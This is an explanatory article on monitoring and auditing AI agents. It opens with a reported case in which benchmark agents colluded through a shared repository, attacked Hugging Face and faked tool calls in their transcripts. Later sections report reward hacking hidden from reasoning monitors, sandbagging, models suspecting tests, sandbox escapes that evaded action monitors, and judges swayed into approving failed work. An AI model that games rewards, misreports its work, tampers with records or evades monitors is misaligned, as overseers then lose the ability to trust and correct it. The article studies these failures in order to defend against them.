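In July 2026, agents at OpenAI tried on a large scale to tamper with the records of their own work. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of test software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared software repository, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

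Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over this message board by July 13. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

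The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they worried that the scorer might read their transcripts and see that they had cheated. OpenAI had not set up such a check. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can swap it. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which was often explicit about what they were trying to do.

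Some of them partly succeeded. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) contain faked tool calls, where the transcript doesn't match what actually ran.

Many agents also edited log files that they could reach from their own workspace. Those edits did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because a separate mechanism recorded the transcripts. The faked tool calls did get into the transcripts, because the agents had interfered with the calls before they were recorded. The transcripts therefore accurately recorded false information, and a hash chain would not have helped. Protecting a log from an agent also requires protecting everything that feeds into it.

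The 7% needs careful interpretation because all the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, such as a harmless command followed by output that it could not have produced. Setting up a fake also left visible traces earlier in the transcript. They found no case of an agent successfully editing an earlier part of its transcript, although many had that goal.

However, the investigators' search missed some fakes that they came across in other ways, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. A really good fake would also be designed to be hard to find. The investigators argue that if agents had progressed from crude tests to tampering that erased its own traces, they would probably have found some cases in between. That is reasonable, but it depends on the search being good enough to find those cases, and they say they can't rule out subtler tampering.

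### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators couldn't query OpenAI's infrastructure directly, so they depended on the company for their data. They also had to find out how much of the agents' activity was missing from it.

The repository and the transcripts recorded the same events. The repository held the messages, and the transcripts held the actions that wrote them. If the transcripts were complete, every message in the repository should trace back to an action in one of them.

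Their first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion, had poor coverage. The investigators sampled 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack, and could find the writer of only three of the 15. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simpler search for any mention of the message board. The two sets partly overlapped and together made up the roughly 1,300 transcripts.

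The investigators then drew a new random sample of 100 messages, leaving out files, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that wrote each message.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Most of the messages in the middle row had an ordinary explanation. Some came after the agent's transcript had ended, and others came from a period whose record was lost when the agent's workspace reset. (The report's detailed breakdown lists seven of these messages instead of six, which makes its total 101, but one message doesn't change the conclusion.)

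From this, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. With 100 messages, the 95% confidence intervals are about 95% to nearly 100% for the first figure and 86% to 97% for the second. A separate estimate that the resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity is consistent with these figures.

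The figures describe messages, so an agent that posted thousands affects them much more than one that posted twice. A fair number of quiet agents could be missing without changing the figures much.

The test is convincing because an agent would have had to alter the message board and the transcript separately. If someone deleted a message from the board, or part of a transcript were lost, the other record would still contain an item with no match.

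The test has blind spots. The sample came from the board, so it could not include messages that had been deleted. The investigators searched the transcripts for agents deleting or editing messages and found attempts but no successes. However, OpenAI copied the board on July 20, and by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The test also didn't cover some information that agents exchanged elsewhere. Because both records came from OpenAI, the comparison alone could not reveal anything the company had left out of both. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

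### Reconciling the refunds

The shop can apply the same method every day to the agent's log of tool calls and the payment provider's list of refunds. The monitor should fetch the list of refunds over its own connection.

The monitor should check that every successful call in the agent's log has a matching refund at the provider, to test whether the logged refunds happened. It should also check that every refund on the provider's list has a matching call in the log, which tests whether the log is complete. Auditors treat these as separate questions, called occurrence and completeness, and Zhao recommends testing both for agents.

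| Agent's log | Provider's list | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Successful call for $40 | Refund of $40 | The records agree |
| Successful call for $40 | No refund | The success message was false, or the refund is still pending |
| Successful call for $40 | Refund of $400 | The tool sent the wrong amount, or someone altered the log |
| No call | Refund of $40 | Someone issued a refund that the log doesn't contain |
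| No call | No refund | Neither record gives any sign of a refund |

A check that starts only from the agent's log would never find the fourth case, because the log has no entry for it. This case matters most if the agent is hiding something, but it doesn't prove that the agent is. Zhao describes an invented firm whose signed and chained agent log passes verification and contains three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The log may simply have lost an entry. Otherwise, either the agent sent the extra email by a route that the log doesn't cover, or a person with access to the account sent it. The right verdict is "cannot tell" until another record shows who sent it. The firm can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the agent its own credentials with the email provider and letting nobody else use them.

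It should also match refunds by the provider's reference number. Two customers can each get $40 back on the same afternoon, so matching by amount might pair a missing refund with another customer's genuine one.

### Estimating what every record missed

Reconciliation can't find an action that is missing from both records. If a trusted counter numbers every action, the last number is the total. Without such a counter, the total has to be estimated, and Theodoro does this using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals.

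Suppose the shop's agent edits customer records. The log shows some of the edits, and the database shows some of them too, but not those that a later edit overwrote. If 48 edits appear in both, 32 only in the log and 12 only in the database, the estimate is

missed by both = (only in log × only in database) / in both = (32 × 12) / 48 = 8

for a total of 100. The reasoning is that the log contains 48 of the 60 edits visible in the database, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of the others, its 80 entries imply 100 edits.

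Theodoro tested a version of this by replaying recorded agent sessions and shutting down the programs that forward the logs for 15 to 45 seconds in each run. On average, 6.8% of the actions were missing from every record. The method's 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, and its median error was about four actions in runs of more than 300. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, many apparently caused by the test laptop sleeping or running low on battery. Counting all 23 as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

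This depended on including the system's final state among the records. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true total in just 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had hit both logs.

The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show, and the interval then contained the true total only 18.7% of the time. An agent hiding its actions could easily cause this kind of selective loss, and nothing in the live test deleted records on purpose. The estimate is therefore much better suited to counting records lost in crashes and outages than to catching an agent that deletes them deliberately.

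## Reading an agent's reasoning

Even a perfect log of the shop's refunds would not contain the agent's reasons for issuing them. The payment provider stores amounts and times, and the shop's database stores only the fields its programmers defined. The only direct evidence of why the agent refunded $40 on order 1187 is its chain of thought, which the agent wrote itself.

Reading an agent's reasoning matters most when two kinds of failure leave the same records, as confusion and lying can. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and found that its outputs were significantly more likely than those of Claude Opus 4.6 to be misleading relative to its chain of thought. This comparison required access to the chain of thought as well as the outputs.

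The chain of thought can also contain plans, while system state shows only what has already happened. If an agent writes that it will delete the complaint once the customer stops replying, a monitor can step in before the agent does so.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is the hardest case for a state check. Suppose the shop asks an agent to search July's refunds for signs of fraud. The agent notices nine suspicious refunds and reports three. It has changed no record and used no forbidden tool, and all three reported cases are genuine. Somebody would have to repeat the search to find the other six, and even that wouldn't show whether the agent hid them or missed them. If the agent's reasoning includes "I can see nine", the monitor has evidence that the agent knew about the other six, which a state check couldn't provide.

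This is still the agent's own account, but an admission is much better evidence than a denial. An agent that writes that it is about to cheat has little reason to make that up, whereas innocent-looking reasoning could come from an innocent agent or from one that left its reasons out. (Reading an agent's prose also lets the agent influence its reviewer, which is why some classifiers never see it.)

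### From 60% to 95%

The best-known comparison comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. They used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to monitor a reasoning model of the o3-mini generation while it trained on programming tasks. The reasoning model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it discovered two general tricks for passing them without finishing the work.

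GPT-4o caught 60% of these hacks when it was given only the agent's tool calls and final output, and 95% when it was also given the agent's chain of thought. It had the actions in both cases, so the experiment measures how much the reasoning adds to them, not how well a monitor would do with the reasoning alone.

The hacks were also easy to recognise from the reasoning, because the agent often wrote plainly that it was going to get around the tests. The 95% figure shows that reasoning can be very informative, but it is a poor guide to what a monitor would catch today, because it covers two crude tricks by a model that had no incentive to hide them.

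### Scoring how much the reasoning reveals

OpenAI followed this in December 2025 with *Monitoring Monitorability*, which has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour from the evidence it receives. The evaluations come in three types:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer.
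- **Process.** The model solves a problem and the monitor works out how, such as which theorems the model applied.
- **Outcome property.** The monitor looks for a property of the result, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

The researchers gave some monitors only the task and the chain of thought. Others received the actions and outputs instead, or everything together. The basic score multiplies the share of bad cases caught by the share of good cases left alone:

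score = catch rate × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores zero.

Interventions need an extra step, because no single answer shows whether the hint caused it. Suppose a model picks answer B 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. The share of the hinted B answers that the hint must account for is at least

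(0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 75%

so a monitor has to attribute at least three quarters of those answers to the hint to get full credit for its catch rate.

Monitors given a model's reasoning did better than monitors given only its actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Most of the models were fairly monitorable, though not perfectly. Part of the advantage of reading the reasoning comes from the design of the tests, since the only action on a multiple-choice question is choosing a letter. The coding tasks are a fairer comparison for agents because they give an action monitor real work to inspect.

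The paper also reported an alarming result that turned out to be false. As one model went through more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), its score on the sandbagging evaluation appeared to fall, which suggested it was learning to underperform without saying so. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the drop to noise. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, but even with 30 attempts per question under each condition, some questions appeared to show an effect by chance. The monitor was then penalized for missing sandbagging that hadn't happened.

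The correction splits the attempts at each question. The first 60% decide whether the question shows a real effect, and the other 40% supply the score, so the same lucky streak can't both qualify a question and raise its score. From about step 600 of training, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified, which was too few to report a score. Any miss rate has the same problem, because you can't measure how well a monitor catches sandbagging if the model doesn't sandbag.

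### A less readable model

OpenAI repeated its monitorability tests on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and this time the drop was real. The system card, the safety document published with the model, reports lower monitorability than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decline also affected monitors with the full context at most output lengths, so seeing the agent's actions as well as its reasoning did not fully make up for the loss.

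The decline was uneven, and on some tests Astra was about as easy to monitor as Sol. Astra also tends to reason more briefly, which leaves a monitor with less to read. When Astra knew about the monitoring, it sometimes got past monitors that saw only its reasoning, but OpenAI's staff say the monitors they use in practice, which see both reasoning and actions, still work reliably.

That is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI sells the model, and it knew what its monitors were supposed to find in these tests. The result also doesn't explain why the reasoning became less informative. A chain of thought is good evidence only if the model needs it, the text reflects what drives the action, and training hasn't taught the model to hide anything. Researchers now have measurements on all three conditions.

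### How much a model can do without writing

A model that can work something out without writing may leave no trace of its reasoning. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers from several competing AI companies and outside groups, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that if a task is hard enough, a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory. Serious misbehaviour often takes planning, so the plan would often be written down.

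UK AISI tests how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without any written working, rating each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that no earlier model had got beyond problems rated at about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 minutes.

When UK AISI first tested Astra, it warned that the problems might have leaked into the training data, which would inflate the result. Mathematics is also an odd proxy for planning sabotage. But even if the true figure were half as large, much of what an agent might do wrong in a shop takes far less than 20 minutes of thought, and some of it, such as deciding to report three suspicious refunds instead of nine, takes none.

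Even when an agent needs to write out its reasoning, the text may not contain what a monitor is looking for. The usual intervention score counts every case in which the monitor fails to see an influence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adds a score that counts only cases in which the model needed its chain of thought to reach the answer, and still finds failures. For example, an agent that has to write out the arithmetic for a month of refunds might not write why it left some of them out.

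### Whether the text reflects the cause

A chain of thought doesn't have to be a complete account of how the model reached its answer, as long as it includes what the monitor needs. Guan and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where a model may not write out that 2 × 2 = 4. The text is then not strictly faithful to the computation, but a monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow it.

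Researchers measure how well a model can control its reasoning text. They ask it to solve a problem while following a rule about that text, such as leaving out specified content, and count how often it complies. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control the text on request probably can't alter it to look acceptable to a monitor either.

In early 2026, OpenAI found that frontier models were surprisingly bad at following a rule in their chains of thought, and that further training and longer thinking made them worse. This was good news for monitoring. Astra later did much better. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

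Astra may not have been the first model with this ability. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Developers had been relying on a property they had not measured in every model.

UK AISI found the same upward trend, but models still struggle to sustain this control when their reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. Its tests gave models explicit instructions, so the results show what models can do, not how often they do it unasked.

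Inferring monitorability from control is also unreliable. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations on 12 models, using a monitor that saw the reasoning but not the final answer, and compared each model's monitorability with its control scores. The relationship varied with the kind of rule and the kind of evaluation. A high control score is a reason to test a model's monitorability directly, but it can't replace that test.

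### Google's training accident

In a deliberate experiment in 2025, Baker and colleagues showed that a model penalised enough for writing about cheating kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. In October 2026, Google described a case in which the same thing had happened by accident.

The safety material for Gemini 4 Argon, introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), describes an incident in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty meant to discourage reward hacking reached the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly.

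During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things, so it helps to put them on one scale. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, then for every 100 at the start of training:

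| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Hacks that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. The remaining mentions presumably used fewer of the telltale words. Anyone tracking those words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

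Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, which is the best evidence that the penalty was responsible. This is still one small run with one comparison, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a large production model. Its direction matches what Baker and colleagues found.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for making the same mistake as Google several times. It adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on readable reasoning in its own risk assessment, and praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of this kind of training pressure.

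Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not keep it informative either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes a model that had to work out whether certain objects would set off a detector. The model was penalised for using the word "detector" in its answer but not in its reasoning. The note reports that such a penalty can affect the reasoning anyway. If so, ordinary training on polished answers could slowly make reasoning less informative without anyone making a mistake that an audit could find.

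### When a monitor sees only actions

If reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring, the fallback is to watch what agents do, but UK AISI found that models are getting better at avoiding detection there too.

In a simulation, UK AISI researchers had models try to escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. A monitor examined the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which UK AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%.

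The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all runs, about 16% ended in an undetected escape. The developers had also switched off the model's usual safeguards. The 45% figure is not quite the monitor's miss rate, because some of the other attempts may have failed for reasons unrelated to the monitor.

The monitor was much better at detecting escapes that took more work, and it caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complex series of actions. This is a good argument for strong sandboxes, because a barrier that takes many steps to cross also gives a monitor more chances to detect the escape.

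The test shows that action monitoring is also becoming less effective, so a developer can't assume it will hold steady while readable reasoning declines. The test doesn't show how many of the missed escapes a reader of the chain of thought would have caught.

### Models that suspect a test

Nearly all the numbers above come from tests, and models increasingly reason about whether they are being tested. In a UK AISI alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation. UK AISI published this result in December 2026 and also reported that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

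A careful agent might mention that it could be in a test without believing it, and carry on as normal. But the figure makes good behaviour in the test much weaker evidence about ordinary use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs. If the runs were typical of real work, its true rate of misbehaviour would very probably be below 0.3%. But if the model voiced suspicion of a test in 960 of them, only 40 runs remain, and 40 clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 7%.

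If the model suspects a test just as often in real work, it might behave equally well in both settings, and discarding all 960 runs is too harsh. But the 96% comes from a test, so it can't show how often the model suspects one when a real customer writes in.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In the replays of Claude Mythos 5's attempted attack, the model often justified its actions by reasoning that its targets were simulated. Test results can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and the investigator can't tell which without knowing what the model believed.

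For now, investigators can often read whether an agent believed it was being tested, because models write such thoughts down. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the task's scenario. It found that metagaming had increased across alignment tests, capability tests and games, and warned that such reasoning may not stay readable. If a later model mentions tests in only 20% of cases, it might be less suspicious than Mythos 5.2, or it might have stopped writing its suspicions down, and investigators couldn't tell which from the percentage alone.

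### How long it will last

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become even harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It examined how different parts of a model's development affect the two warning signs: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control the text of its reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training could do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could both increase control. The researchers call the two signs imperfect proxies for monitorability.

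This is a marked change from OpenAI's earlier results. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, and the later study of control found that more training after the initial stage made models less able to control their reasoning. Both findings may have been right about the models of the time, but they didn't carry over to the next generation, which is a good reason to be careful with any forecast here, including the pessimistic one.

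A more hopeful view is that reasoning will stay readable for the tasks that matter most. In one OpenAI test, Astra had to solve a mathematics problem while doing another task. A monitor that had the full context and was told to look for irrelevant mathematics detected it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide reasoning that it needs to write, so the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

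One good reply is that the monitor knew what sort of thing to look for. Another is that working through a mathematics problem is unusually hard to disguise. The limit on what models can do without written reasoning also moves. If models go from doing 6 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing it out to doing 40 minutes' worth in one generation, the set of tasks that need written reasoning is shrinking quickly. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* found that monitoring can fail even on tasks that do need it.

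People also disagree about how much of the decline developers could prevent. In September 2026 The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, a technique in which the model processes the same text several times internally before writing anything. Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that such techniques could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that the downward trend did not depend on architectural changes.

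If Pachocki is right, the limited use of recurrent depth explains little of Astra's decline. That would make the decline harder to reverse, because a company can drop a technique but won't stop making its models more capable just to keep them readable. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes increase what a model can do without writing, so a developer that used recurrent depth more heavily could make its models' reasoning much harder to read.

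Developers have some ways to make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes training models so that their reasoning reveals what influenced them. That might work, but it means rewarding a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, and the model could learn to write whatever the monitor scores well. Google's accident shows how badly such pressure can go wrong when the reward is slightly off.

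Another reply is that a better-behaved model needs less watching. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models that may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor, and OpenAI treats Astra's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers intend, as the main protection. But OpenAI judges that alignment partly by reading Astra's reasoning, so as the reasoning becomes less informative, part of the evidence that the model is safe becomes weaker.

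The better evidence suggests that models are becoming harder to monitor. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The evidence about timing is weaker, since much of the measured decline comes from a few models released within months of one another. OpenAI has said that it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a limit, which it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned.

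## How an agent's explanations sway its reviewer

Suppose the agent that handled order 1187 writes, "The customer's photo shows a cracked lid, so the $40 refund is within policy." A reviewer can use this sentence as evidence, because it shows what the agent took into account and mentions a photo the reviewer can open. But the sentence is also an argument for approving the refund, made by the agent under review.

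This can cause trouble even when the agent is honest. An agent that had opened the wrong customer's photo might write the same sentence just as confidently, and a reviewer that can't open the photo has only the agent's argument to go on. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's chain of thought can make judges (models that grade an agent's work) accept many more failed runs, even when the agent's actions and the screenshots stay the same.

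Removing the agent's prose, as Anthropic does in Claude Code, is only a partial remedy, because judges also approve too much bad work when they read no explanation from the agent.

### Judges that agree too easily

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen models on about 1,300 recorded runs of agents using websites or desktop software. The models judged whether each agent had completed its task. They saw the task, the screenshots and the agent's actions, but none of its explanations. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with those of scripts that could inspect the state of the website or computer.

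Every model was better at recognising success than failure. The researchers call this agreement bias. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 96% of the successful runs but caught only 40% of the failed ones. If 35 runs in 100 are good, which is roughly the average across the two benchmarks, it would approve 34 good runs and 39 bad ones. (The paper's text puts the lowest catch rate at about 50%, but its results for individual models go down to 34%.)

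The judges often wrote out reasons for approving flawed work. In one type of shopping task, an agent has to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searches for the product, puts the first result in the cart and stops without sorting by price or checking out, and the judge accepts this as a success.

The usual ways of improving a judge helped little. On the web tasks, asking the judge to reason step by step raised the catch rate from 44% to 47%, and taking a majority vote over several verdicts raised it to 48%. Voting helps only if a single verdict is more likely to be right than wrong, and on failed web runs a single verdict was right about 48% of the time. Criteria written for the benchmark raised the catch rate to 53%, but the judge accepted fewer of the successful runs.

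Andrade and colleagues propose a remedy with two steps. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes down what a good run would involve. It then sees the whole run and uses those expectations to judge it. For a damaged order, it might write that the agent should look up the order, check for an earlier refund and confirm that the payment went through. An agent that skipped the refund check would then be easier to catch.

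| Judge | Failures caught, one step | Failures caught, two steps | Successes accepted, one step | Successes accepted, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 51% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most. Its share of failures caught rose by 25 percentage points and its overall accuracy by 14. The two-step judges rejected a few more successful runs, but some of those runs had succeeded by luck. For example, the scripts pass an agent that buys the first result if it is the cheapest, but a two-step judge may reject the run because the agent never checked that it was.

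The difference also mattered when a judge supervised an agent while it worked. On the web tasks, the agent succeeded 45% of the time alone, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with a two-step judge. The two-step judge used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for the ordinary judge.

These are 2025 models, and the strongest of them, GPT-5, had the smallest bias. But the researchers found that the bias grows with the gap in ability between agent and judge, so a company that has a cheap model review its best agent may still get a reviewer that agrees very readily.

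### When "unverified" disappears from a summary

A monitor often reads a summary of an agent's work instead of the original record, and each rewrite can omit details. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied what happens when a rewrite leaves out the fact that nobody has verified a claim.

Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with verified authorisation, such as a $480 refund to a customer in a support ticket. Each monitor read the proposed action with a short note, then approved or refused the action. One version of the note attributed the authorisation to a planning agent and carried the label "UNVERIFIED". Another contained only the claim "this action is authorized". The table shows how often four of the monitors approved the risky actions.

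| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Bare claim | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B approved actions less often when a warning marked the claim of authorisation as unverified. Without the warning, they approved the actions about as often as if someone had verified the claim. Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B approved nearly everything that came with a claim of authorisation, even when it was explicitly marked as unverified.

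Most of the 11 monitors were small, older models, which may be easier to sway than those a large company would use. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model that Hu used through a hosted service, went from 6% with the warning to over 98% without it.

Recording who made a claim isn't enough to stop a reviewer from approving risky actions. Qwen2.5-14B still approved 87% of them when the note described the authorisation only as "requester-reported".

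Ordinary software can remove the warning without an attacker's involvement. Hu had models summarise notes that contained the warning, and 10% to 13% of the summaries omitted it completely. Models that compressed notes for an agent's long-term memory lost it in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

Hu then connected the parts into a pipeline in which one model summarised the note, another compressed it for memory, and a third decided on the action. Hu tried three monitors as the third model, and they approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 5% or less when they saw the original warning.

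Even with the warning in place, the monitors did not distinguish well between safe and unsafe requests. They also refused 47% to 100% of the safe requests that carried it, such as restarting a test server. After the pipeline had processed the notes, they refused none of the safe requests. The warning had made the monitors more cautious about all requests, and they approved too many once it was lost.

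Fixes that rely on prose were unreliable. A better summariser kept the wording 98% of the time, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. The summariser tended to state the authorisation first and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim. Hu also told monitors to accept only verified authorisation. This removed the effect in two Qwen models but made it larger in a third, and Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many requests whose authorisation was marked as verified.

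Hu therefore proposes attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data, which the monitor reads directly before it approves anything. For order 1187, the record might have separate fields for the action, the claim that a manager approved it, and the claim's source and verification status. The status would start as "unverified", and only the shop's approval system could change it.

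Hu hasn't built such a system. In one of the paper's tests, the status was in a JSON field (labelled data that software can read). One summariser preserved its meaning about 85% of the time and another only 10%, though the second had preserved it every time in ordinary prose. A structured field therefore helps only if software copies it past the summariser unchanged. If the agent can write to the field itself, "verified" is no more reliable than the "success" that failing agents wrote in AppWorld.

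### Training a model against a judge

The agents in these experiments weren't trying to please their judges. Training can add pressure to do so, because a model rewarded for approval can learn to win it without getting better at the task.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, demonstrated this on grade-school math problems. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and ran this cycle twice. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

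The approval rate combines correct and incorrect answers:

approval rate = accuracy × (share of correct answers approved) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers approved)

Even a judge that approves everything can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, so

approval rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

With 20% accuracy, the gap could be at most 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy started at 84%, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and it was about 9.

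Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning, so the 74-point gap is closer to a stress-test result than a forecast. But accuracy is also low when companies give agents tasks that are nearly too hard for them. The effect isn't certain to appear, either. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a larger Gemma model, the approval rate became inflated in three of five runs.

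Using the judge's approval as the reward caused the inflation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap hardly changed. Similarly, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that one small model's accuracy stayed flat when it was trained for a judge's approval but rose by 5.4 points when it was trained on correct answers.

That paper also gives an example of an accepted wrong answer. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A stronger model accepted the answer, presumably because everything except the last sum was right.

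A company can run into the same problem without training anything. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and had a judge pick the best one. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points above the share that passed the tests. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 59 points, but the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

Adding more judges didn't stop wrong answers from being accepted. Zhou assembled a panel of three models from different companies, and only one of the models had been the judge in training. The panel accepted a mathematics answer only if all three models approved it, but it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

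### Giving the judge something to compare

Making the judge commit to its own answer did work. Zhou first told it to recompute each answer and reject any it was unsure of, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the answer it was judging was still in view.

There is a simple reason to expect this. If a judge works independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. So

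share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

Working alone, this judge solved 93% of the problems, so it should have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers. It accepted 72%, which means that the answer it was shown had influenced its supposedly independent calculation.

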